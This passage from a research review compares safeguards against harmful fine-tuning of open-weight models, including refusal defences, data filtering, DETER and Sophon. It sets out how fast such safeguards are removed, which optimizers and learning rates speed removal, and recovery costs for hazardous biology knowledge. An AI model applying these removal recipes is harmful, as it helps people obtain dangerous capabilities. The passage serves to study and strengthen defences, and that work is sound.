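All the attacks used the same seed, and the runs at three learning rates were different attacks, not repetitions of one. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain a pattern that recurred across four models and six defences, but it could more plausibly explain the exceptions. VAA held on Zephyr at all three learning rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but those runs started from the same defended copy, and another copy made by the same method might have behaved differently.

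All the attacks also used the same set of harmful examples. The longer runs only repeated those examples, so the experiment tested the effect of more training but not of more data.

### When the attack damages the model

An attacker usually wants a model that is both willing and competent. The self-destruction strategy relies on this, and it is why Zloczower and colleagues measured capability throughout. These are the four defended runs at the highest learning rate for which they give figures on both scales:

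| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | No higher than 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model more harmful without reducing its capability. The model also got better at the test questions, perhaps because fine-tuning repaired some damage that the defence had done.

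CTRAP's trap worked on Zephyr, but only weakly. The attack lowered the model's capability by seven points, and the model still answered harmful requests about as usefully as the undefended Llama-3.1 did after its attack. The attacked model's capability was 16 points below that of the undefended Zephyr as released, but nine of those points were lost before the attack started.

The attack on VAA's Qwen3 did far more damage. The model's capability score of 0.255 is about what guessing would earn, since most of the questions offer four answers. Harmfulness fell back as well, which makes sense because the judge was scoring how useful the replies were, and a broken model gives poor help with anything. Oddly, the largest loss of capability in these examples came from VAA, an anchoring method that was not designed to cause one.

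This gives more protection against an attacker who wants help with a difficult technical project than against one who wants abusive messages, which a much less capable model can still write. The attacker can also save copies of the model during training and use the best one, so the final score may understate what the attack produced. For Qwen3, the peak of 0.363 is therefore the more relevant harmfulness figure.

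A lower capability score can also count for or against a defence, depending on the scoring. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplies a model's safety by its capability at regular points in the attack and combines the products into one score. A model that is safe only because it is useless therefore can't get full marks. But a self-destructing model also loses marks when it collapses under attack, even though its designers intended the collapse. Such a model should have high capability before the attack and either low harmfulness or low capability afterwards.

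### How long the delay lasts

People who value a safeguard for the extra compute it takes to remove can accept all these results, since they claimed only that it would cause a delay. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is substantially more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. A test that measures only the final state would miss this difference.

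The reply is sound, but 400 steps is still a small number. At the price Casper and colleagues estimated, the additional 350 steps would cost a few dollars. An eightfold increase adds little when the attacker only has to undo a refusal, because the starting cost is tiny.

The curves of Zloczower and colleagues also show delays of less than eightfold in most cases. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so a typical delay seems to be a fraction of an epoch. They do not report how many times more training the defended models needed.

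Part of the early flat stretch in each curve would have appeared even without a defence, because the attack program raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 337 steps. An attacker planning a shorter run would have raised it sooner, so Zloczower and colleagues warn that their early measurements do not show the least training an attacker would need.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's own results offer little support for long delays. Their score credits a model for every stretch of the attack during which it remains both safe and capable. The best of three defended Llama models scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly later Llama release scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test. The other two defended models scored below the undefended one, and a model defended with a method called TAR came last of all eleven because its capability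 had collapsed.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a long delay, with some attacks on Llama-2 lasting 100 epochs. It also includes RepNoise, whose template Zloczower and colleagues had not tested, and its own new method, BECON. The figures are percentages of replies to harmful questions that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
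|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |

Three of the defences show a late-stage gain. A tester who stopped after five epochs would have reported almost complete protection for Vaccine, Booster and BECON, and by epoch 50 about half of the replies were unsafe. (These are mostly single runs. RepNoise's 15.7% at 20 epochs was lucky, since two further seeds gave 44.4% and 36.9%.)

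But the delay of tens of epochs depended on a low learning rate. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, making it ten times as high, Booster reached 49.1% and BECON 47.9% after five epochs, close to what each had reached after 50 epochs at the lower rate.

That reduces the total compute the attack needs, but not necessarily the ratio of that compute to what an attack on an undefended model needs. A higher learning rate may speed up both attacks equally, which would leave the ratio unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues did not include an undefended model in these tests, so their table shows that the attacks took longer than five epochs at the lower rate, but not how much of that time was due to the defences. Measuring that requires attacking an undefended model with the same recipe, as Zloczower and colleagues rightly insist.

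Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and some simple mathematics makes this unsurprising. Part of their method is to make the harmful loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. When it is large, a learning rate low enough to be stable in the sharp directions may make very slow progress in the gentle ones. For a loss shaped like a smooth bowl and a suitable learning rate, they show that

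$$L(\theta_t)-L^{*}\ \le\ \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^{*}\big)$$

where $L^{*}$ is the lowest loss the attacker could reach and $t$ is the number of steps. Under these conditions, the attacker needs at most about $0.69\,\kappa$ steps to close half the distance to that optimum. With $\kappa$ at 1,000 that is roughly 690 steps, and doubling $\kappa$ doubles it. The defender can raise the limit but can't remove it while $\kappa$ is finite.

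The formula gives only an upper limit, so the attacker may well be faster. This is why BECON also flattens the loss around the released weights, much as Booster does. Real language models don't have bowl-shaped losses, and in principle an attacker could get stuck somewhere, as Sophon's designers hoped. Still, a defence that works by slowing training is by design a delay, and even that delay may be easy to remove. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), slower training is useful against accidental misuse, but an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed by making the model somewhat larger.

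A delay can be all a defender needs when customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, because the company can limit how long training lasts. The first-mover argument is much weaker here, since the attacker no longer chooses how long to train. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who hid 200 harmful examples among arithmetic problems in a dataset of 1,000. After 20 epochs, Llama-2 with ordinary safety training gave unsafe replies to 23.9% of harmful questions, compared with 9.1% for Booster and 3.7% for BECON. If the company allows at most 20 epochs, what would have happened at epoch 50 matters little.

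With published weights, the two views can still lead to different verdicts on the same curve. An image classifier that recovers after 50 epochs, when training from scratch would have taken five, has passed the test of Deng and colleagues, but its resistance has also eroded in the way Zloczower and colleagues describe. Most of the defended language models fail on both views, because unlocking them took a few thousand steps at most, and nobody could train a comparable model from scratch in anywhere near that few.

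Those models, however, had only been taught to refuse. The unlearning method was designed to remove knowledge of biology, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers so they could compare it with the other methods. All 72 attacks were therefore attempts to undo refusal, which is probably easier than restoring knowledge that has been removed.

Nguyen and colleagues ran one small test on knowledge. They used an existing unlearning method to make Zephyr forget hazardous biology, with and without BECON's additional loss terms, and then retrained it on the same kind of material. After three epochs, the model without those terms had risen from 26% to 51% on a four-choice biology test, while the model with them was still at 26%, about the level of guessing. When they increased the number of retraining examples to 60, the scores were 63% and 36%. This gap is large, but the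 gaps in their refusal tests were also large after five epochs and later closed.

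## The view that resistance is a matter of degree and should be raised during pretraining

Nguyen and colleagues slowed the return of biology knowledge by altering a finished model. Other researchers think the developer should act earlier, during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, accept that an attacker can always teach a released model the restricted domain, and write that "the goal is to raise its cost while preserving useful capabilities". On this view, resistance is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure how hard a safeguard is to remove and then try to make it harder.

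The argument for starting early is that learning is hard to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pre-training gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly affects which of them it displays. If developers keep a subject out of pre-training, they don't have to remove it later. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods for resisting tampering might also work better during pre-training, which is roughly what Glarou and Jaggi later tried.

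People who hold this view can accept Zloczower and colleagues' point that resistance fades. They need a trustworthy way to measure how much compute it takes to recover a blocked capability, but not the from-scratch standard.

### Leaving documents out

The simplest method is data filtering, which removes documents about the restricted domain before training begins. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from biology papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter dropped all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them.

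In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Even so, the filtered models lost little general ability. The model with the weaker filter scored 44.7% on a broad academic exam, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading.

To measure the loss of biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the four-choice questions from WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore discarded 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, and the models with strong and weak filtering scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In a harder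 format, where the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

That advantage was modest to begin with. Llama 3.1, a widely used model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions. The experiment therefore shows how filtering affects a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might learn more from the documents that remain.

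O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 80,000 passages for two epochs, or 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, updating all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of restricted text. The filtered models resisted attack for far longer, but the test ended at 10,000 steps, and the paper doesn't report how many times more compute an attack on them takes than one on the unfiltered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost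 performance, and estimate that an attacker who already had suitable documents could recover it for under $100.

The attack was long by the standards of the field. O'Brien and colleagues list the longest attacks in ten earlier works that tried to elicit dual-use biology from language models. Four of the ten stopped after 20 steps or fewer, too soon to detect most late-stage gains, and the longest ran for 3,000. But steps alone are a poor measure, because the 3,000-step attack used only one example per step. Two shorter attacks, of 500 and 1,000 steps, used much larger batches and may have shown the model up to 64,000 examples each. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 160,000, making it at least two and a half times as long as any of the others by this measure.

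Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI found its data filtering ineffective when it tested gpt-oss, and that filtering out a niche scientific topic has not produced durable protection either. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but outsiders can't easily check this because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

### Recovering knowledge and teaching it

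As the *UNO* tests on image generators showed, a low score before an attack can mean either that knowledge is hidden or that it is missing. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a way to distinguish the two in language models. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked it about the rest. They had chosen the facts so that nobody could guess the rest from those used in training, so any improvement had to come from information still in the weights. With the unlearning methods of the time, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

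O'Brien and colleagues repeated their long attack using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, which is good evidence that these models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

The difference between hidden and missing knowledge determines what data the attacker needs. An attacker can recover hidden knowledge by fine-tuning on a sample of material from the field, or sometimes on any ordinary text, because the model already contains the rest. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find documents that contain it. Removing the knowledge therefore makes the attacker depend on data as well as computing power.

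Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences and can help predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish them in full. Maiwald and colleagues tested this dependence in such models, training versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a complete collection of proteins and some with viral proteins removed. When they left out only certain families of virus, a 650-million-weight model got worse on those families but hardly changed on the others. An attacker interested in a missing family would probably need sequences from it.

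In this case the sequences are public. Fine-tuning on them brought the filtered models back to the level of the unfiltered ones at every size, for at most $79 of compute. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the data.

They also found that an attacker can recover some of the blocked capability using permitted data. When they fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original performance. Apparently part of what the model lacked was a general skill at predicting mutations, which it could learn from any protein. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead, so the missing viral data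 still made a difference.

### Finer filters and removable modules

A mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences that teach the restricted subject, so removing the whole document also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve. A classifier marked each token as medical or not, and in the stricter version of the method the training program blanked out the medical ones. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering harmed biology ability less than removing whole documents did.

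Rathi and Radford report that a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe the models before any attack, and the differences under attack were much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as a model altered by RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal response to restricted text in a random direction. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

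Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, keep the restricted text in the training data but control where the model stores what it learns from it. They add a small module for each restricted subject and direct the training on that subject mostly into its module. The developer can then delete the virology module, for example, from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted laboratories. The reduced model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data and much better than one altered by unlearning. The test gave the attacker only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly recover the capability, even from filtered models.

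### Training against the subject

Filtering only removes documents about the restricted domain and doesn't teach the model how to behave on it. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the removed documents as negative examples, so that pretraining actively trains the model against the subject.

They started from Rathi and Radford's medical stand-in. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical ones until they had cut 20% of the corpus. This caught 99% of the medical documents, along with a larger number that weren't medical. They kept the top-ranked quarter of the removed text for the negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step in the opposite direction on a batch of this text. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of update are

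$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;B_F)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the error in predicting the next token, $B$ is a batch of permitted text and $B_F$ is a batch of medical text. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The factor $c$ sets how hard each of these steps pushes, and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computing cost of pre-training.

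This is the reversed training that Deng and colleagues found unstable in image classifiers. In DETER, it balanced resistance and general ability better than any of the six alternatives Glarou and Jaggi tried, including one that stopped lowering a word's probability once it was as unlikely as a random guess. They suggest that the ordinary training steps between the reversed ones maintain useful predictions elsewhere, so the reversed steps don't need a carefully designed target.

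To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on papers held back from training. For each model, they chose the learning rate that reached this loss fastest, which is fairer than using one rate for all. The table shows each model's token count as a multiple of the count for the filtered model of the same size.

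| Weights in the model | Document filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 20.36 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered, so the RMU column shows how little unlearning added. The best evidence for acting during pre-training is another comparison, at 521 million weights. When they applied the same reversed loss to the same medical documents after pre-training, the multiplier was only 1.06, compared with 13.53 for DETER.

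The multiplier of 20 is rough. Each step of the attack covered 40,960 tokens, so the attacker overcame the model protected only by filtering in about two and a half steps and DETER in about 51. If the filtered model had needed half a step more or less, the multiplier would have been about 17 or 26. DETER would still be far ahead of the other methods in either case.

Only DETER took many more tokens to undo as model size increased, from 0.39 million in the smallest model to 2.09 million in the largest. The number rose from 0.16 million to 0.23 million for token filtering and fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million for document filtering alone. In the protein models, however, filtering alone took more compute to undo in the larger model. Full recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) at 650 million weights and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. But the larger model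 uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, which could account for the whole increase.

The reversed steps can also begin partway through pre-training. When Glarou and Jaggi began them with pre-training 60% complete, the multipliers were higher, at 3.67, 6.78 and 16.01 for the three smaller models, but the late start hurt the models' performance in biology more. At 521 million weights, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the late start's resistance and left the model better at biology, so a developer who cares about ordinary users might still prefer the early start.

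Their experiments also show that a model's initial weakness is a poor guide to its resistance. An optimizer keeps a running record of recent updates, and the standard method uses separate records for ordinary and reversed steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used one shared record instead, a model with 224 million weights became far worse at medical text, with a loss 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 for a model with separate records. Yet the attacker needed less fine-tuning to restore it (2.47 times the filtered reference, compared with 3.35), because almost all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

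### Matching a loss and matching a skill

Loss on medical papers is a convenient target for calculating these multipliers because it changes smoothly even in models too small to beat guessing on an exam. But a model can lower this loss by learning the papers' usual headings, statistical phrases and common vocabulary without getting better at answering medical questions correctly, which is presumably what an attacker wants.

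Glarou and Jaggi checked this with four sets of medical questions. They again measured loss, here on the text of the correct answer. A higher loss is worse because it means the model assigned that text a lower probability. For the models with 521 million weights, the figures below show how much each model's loss exceeded the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Extra loss on medical answers before the attack | Extra loss on medical answers when the model matched the unfiltered model on papers |
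|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

None of the models had caught up with the unfiltered model on the questions. The DETER model's loss was still 2.32 higher, which means that it gave each token of a correct answer, on average, about a tenth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The gaps for the smaller DETER models were larger, at 2.84 and 2.71. Token filtering ended at almost the same level as DETER with about a ninth of the fine-tuning.

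The attack on the document-filtered model ended after about three steps, when the model matched the unfiltered one on medical papers. By then it was slightly worse at medical questions than before the attack. It had probably learned the style of the papers but none of the medicine. Every multiplier in the earlier table is therefore relative to an attack that hadn't restored the skill at all. If the target level were a score on medical questions, every method would take more compute to overcome, but nobody has measured what the ratios between them would be.

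For their two largest models, Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 8 million and 16 million tokens. At the end, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the models with document filtering alone, and the gap was wider for the larger model. But token filtering had by then matched DETER, so DETER's advantage over it in the multipliers partly reflected how long the model took to recover. Combining the two methods might work better, but Glarou and Jaggi left that to future work.

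A loss target can also overestimate the compute an attacker needs. In the largest protein models, the estimate would have been at least double the true amount, because the ability to predict the effects of mutations returned after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning, before the loss on viral sequences recovered. A safe estimate requires measuring both the loss and the skill the attacker wants.

### How far the medical results reach

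Medicine is a broad subject that makes up a noticeable share of the web, and a classifier can recognize most of it. A dangerous specialty may be narrower and harder to separate from harmless science. Casper and colleagues raise this problem for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi say that their results don't establish the same trend for hazardous abilities, or for models with more than about a billion weights.

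They also pre-trained each model only once. Their averages are over three seeds that changed the order of the fine-tuning data, so they reflect variation between fine-tuning runs but not between pretraining runs. A second DETER model trained from different random initial weights could be more or less resistant by an unknown amount. Maiwald and colleagues' protein results have the same gap, which makes small differences between model sizes harder to trust in both studies.

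In the DETER comparison, the attacker reached the loss target within the test against every method. Against the largest DETER model, this took only about 0.01% as many tokens as the model's pre-training had used. The result is compatible with the aim of only raising the compute an attacker needs, but the case for DETER depends on the multiplier growing further in larger models, where no one has yet tested it.

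It is also unclear whether an attacker on a DETER model is recovering knowledge or teaching it. The filter removed nearly all the medical documents, which suggests teaching. But before the attack, the 521-million-weight model's loss on medical papers was 11.1 higher than the unfiltered model's. Guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens, a typical vocabulary, would give a total loss of only 10.8. A model that does worse than guessing must be avoiding the right words, which requires having learned something about where they belong. The attacker needed about 39 steps to match the unfiltered model here, and some of those steps may have served to undo this avoidance, which might not require medical text. Fine-tuning a DETER model on unrelated articles, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, would help settle the question.

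## Whether low accuracy at the end of a test would have stayed low

A flat recovery curve can mean that an attack will never work or that it hasn't worked yet, and testers can't tell which without training for longer. Deng and colleagues trained for longer in part of one experiment, and their results are the clearest example of how much the assessment of a safeguard can depend on when testers stop training.

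### One safeguard, several optimizers

In most of their tests, Deng and colleagues attacked Sophon's protected models with the Momentum optimizer. In one experiment they also tried four others, with CAFormer as the model and CIFAR-10 as the restricted domain. Under Momentum and a close variant called Nesterov, accuracy was still below 11% after 20 epochs, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Adadelta and Adam, which adjust the update size separately for each weight, also made little progress at first, but then their accuracy climbed steeply. Adadelta went from 17.6% at epoch 10 to 31.4% at epoch 15 and 56.4% at epoch 20, and Adam went from 10.0% to 23.2% to 50.2% over the same epochs. Adagrad, another adaptive optimizer, also rose late, but its runs varied too much for an average to be informative. Where accuracy was rising, Deng and colleagues continued the attack for another 30 epochs,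 until it converged.

| Attack stops after | Momentum | Adadelta | Adam | Training from scratch | What a tester would have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 10.2 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 60 to 63 | The safeguard holds against all three optimizers |
| 20 epochs | 10.6 | 56.4 | 50.2 | 62 to 64 | It is weakening against two of them, but starting from scratch still gives better accuracy |
| 50 epochs | Not tested | 78.8 | 75.6 | About 65 | The protected model ends up more accurate than one trained from scratch, though less accurate than the original |

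(The last from-scratch figure follows from the gains that Deng and colleagues report. The original model reached 87.3% with Adadelta and 89.9% with Adam after 20 epochs.)

At epoch 10, all five Adam runs had 10.0% accuracy. A tester who stopped there would have seen no hint of a rise, because repeating the attack showed only how consistent its results were up to that point.

Sophon's simulated attacks use Adam, so the defence was designed with that optimizer in mind. In the real Adam attack, accuracy stayed low for about 2,500 updates before it began to climb.

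Deng and colleagues extended only the attacks whose accuracy was already rising. They stopped the Momentum and Nesterov attacks at epoch 20, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have risen later. This matters because the main tests on other datasets and designs also used Momentum, and accuracy rose in some of them. ResNet-50's accuracy rose at every measurement, from 11.0% after one epoch to 16.7% after 20. VGG's jumped from 10.8% at epoch 10 to 17.4% at epoch 15, then rose by less than a point. Either rise might have continued with longer training, or stopped.

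### Why progress can start late

The likely explanation is that the defence leaves the weights on a plateau, a region where the gradient for the restricted task is very small or does not point in a useful direction.

Suppose a protected classifier has the same internal response to every restricted picture and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. For a picture of a cat, training pushes the score for "cat" up by 0.9 units and every other score down by 0.1. In a batch with equal numbers of each class, every score gets one upward push of 0.9 for every nine downward pushes of 0.1, so the pushes cancel exactly in the final layer. Training therefore leaves that layer unchanged, even though the model gets nearly everything wrong. A real protected model would respond slightly differently to different pictures, which would leave a small gradient.

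Momentum takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so if every gradient is 1,000 times smaller, the weights move 1,000 times more slowly. Adaptive optimizers divide the gradient by an estimate of its usual size. Staib, Reddi and colleagues (2019), in *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods*, write an idealized version as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, G_t^{-1/2} g_t, \qquad G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[g_t g_t^{\top}\big]$$

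where $g_t$ is the gradient on a random batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every gradient shrinks by some factor, $G_t^{1/2}$ shrinks by the same factor and the step stays the same size. In practice, optimizers add a tiny constant to the divisor, so this works until the gradients are about as small as that constant.

Staib and colleagues studied saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction. Near a saddle point, the rescaling makes the random noise from batch to batch about equally strong in every direction, so some of it pushes the weights in a direction that leads out. They conclude that adaptive methods escape saddle points faster than ordinary gradient descent. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about Adam. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) includes a demonstration on a simple surface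 in which Adadelta left a saddle point first, while Momentum and Nesterov took much longer. Accuracy also rose first with Adadelta in the Sophon test. A toy surface is weak evidence about a network as large as CAFormer, but Momentum and Nesterov did eventually escape, which is a reason not to assume that the flat Sophon runs were permanently stuck.

Escape also speeds up as it goes. Near a saddle point, the distance $a_t$ that the weights have moved along the way out grows by roughly a constant factor per step:

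$$a_t \approx a_0\,(1+\eta\lambda)^t$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards. If the distance grows by 1% per step and has to increase 10,000-fold, escape takes about 926 steps. After three quarters of them, the weights have covered only a tenth of the distance, and accuracy may not have moved at all. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) describes this pattern in small networks that learn to imitate another network. The loss stays on a plateau and then falls rapidly. The length of the plateau depends mostly on how complex the imitated network is, and hardly at all on the size of the learner.

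Nguyen and colleagues, whose BECON method creates a plateau on purpose, derive a limit on how fast an attacker can progress. For bowl-shaped losses and small learning rates, it is

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^{*} \ \ge\ \left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{t+1}\!\big(L(\theta_0)-L^{*}\big)\ -\ c\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{t-i}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

The left side is how far the attacker is from the lowest possible loss $L^{*}$, $\kappa$ is the condition number, and $c$ depends mainly on the learning rate. The sum covers the gradient at every step of the attack, but BECON makes gradients small only around the released weights. Once the attack leaves that area, the sum can grow quickly and the limit stops restricting the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a small gradient doesn't mean the model is close to the attacker's goal. The loss can therefore plateau well above $L^{*}$.

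The effect of rescaling is simple arithmetic, and researchers have shown in idealized settings that adaptive optimizers escape saddle points faster and that rapid progress can follow a plateau. It is a conjecture that Sophon's protected model sits on a plateau, because Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but not gradients. For language models, Zloczower and colleagues draw a flat stretch followed by a steep drop as one possible mechanism, and they don't claim that it applies to every defence of this kind.

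A duller explanation is that the Momentum attack was simply slow. On the *unprotected* model, Momentum took five epochs to reach 79.7%, while Adadelta reached 80.1% in one. If the same ratio held for the protected model, Momentum would need about 100 epochs to get as far as Adadelta did in 20. But speed is probably not the whole story. In a separate test with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the default Momentum attack brought the unprotected model to 74.1% after one epoch and 86.0% after five, nearly as fast as Adadelta. The protected model was still at 10.0% after 20 epochs. This favours the plateau explanation, with the caveat that the two tests seem to have used different protected copies. (At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, accuracy after one epoch was 1.0% in one test and 10.0% in the other.)

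### Could a curve stay flat forever?

Sophon aims for a local optimum that an attacker could hardly escape. Rosati and colleagues, in their 2026 work on slowing down fine-tuning, think this is unlikely to work. They cite theoretical work suggesting that bad local optima are rare in deep networks and that finding one on purpose takes an infeasible amount of computing. Training methods that add noise can also escape them. They also doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, because an attacker can safely use a higher learning rate on a flatter surface.

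However, some traps are permanent. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) examines networks that lose the ability to learn new tasks and identifies two kinds of trap. In one, some of the network's units are saturated, so their output no longer responds to changes and they receive no gradient. In the other, units have become copies of one another and stay that way because they receive identical updates. The paper proves that standard gradient-based training cannot leave either trap. Adam's rescaling wouldn't help with a gradient of exactly zero, because it would still be zero after rescaling.

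So a safeguard could in principle keep the accuracy curve flat for as long as the attacker uses standard training. But the attacker could also add noise or randomly switch off units during training, and the same paper discusses how either can make these traps unstable. Nobody has shown that a published safeguard puts a model in such a trap. Sophon's protected CAFormer was not fully in one, since its accuracy didn't stay at 10% when it was fine-tuned with Adam or Adadelta.

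### What an unfinished attack measures

If a patient is alive at the end of a five-year study, medical researchers normally record a survival time of more than five years, which statisticians call a censored observation. Recording exactly five years would understate the patient's survival, and recording a cure would assume too much. Survival analysis can combine censored and complete observations, but it can't estimate survival beyond the longest follow-up, however many patients take part.

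An attack that hasn't reached its target level by epoch 20 is censored in the same way. Twenty epochs is only a lower bound on the budget it needs, so any compute multiplier calculated from that figure is also a lower bound.

However, the bound applies only to the recipe that the tester used. The attacker is free to choose another, so the cost of recovery is that of the cheapest recipe that works:

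$$C_{\text{recovery}} = \min_{r}\, C_r$$

where $C_r$ is the cost with recipe $r$. Showing that one $C_r$ is large puts no lower bound on the minimum.

Rosati and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 models could relearn hazardous biology. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a model defended with TAR, a method that trains against simulated attacks, rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% accuracy by the end of the test at 510 steps. At $5\times10^{-6}$ it reached 60.9% in about 126 steps, and at $10^{-5}$ it reached 63.8% in about 66. A model defended with RepNoise reached 46.8% in 510 steps at the lowest rate but 62.9% in 40 steps at the next one. Someone who had run only the attack at the lowest rate could have correctly reported that it needed more than 510 steps to recover the capability, and a reader could easily have taken this to mean that *any* attack would.

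Fine-tuning settings can also keep accuracy flat for a while in a model with no defence. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, Sophon's *unprotected* model stayed at 10.0% until epoch 10, then averaged 23.5% at epoch 15 and 41.9% at epoch 20. The protected model stayed at 10.0% for 15 epochs before averaging 39.2%. The high learning rate could account for most of that delay, so the late gain is not clear evidence that the safeguard was weakening.

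Their test on STL, a small set of object photographs, has a milder version of this problem. The protected model reached only 11.0% accuracy, but the test ended while the unprotected model used for comparison was still improving quickly, from 61.1% at epoch 15 to 71.7% at epoch 20.

### Doubling the length of the attack

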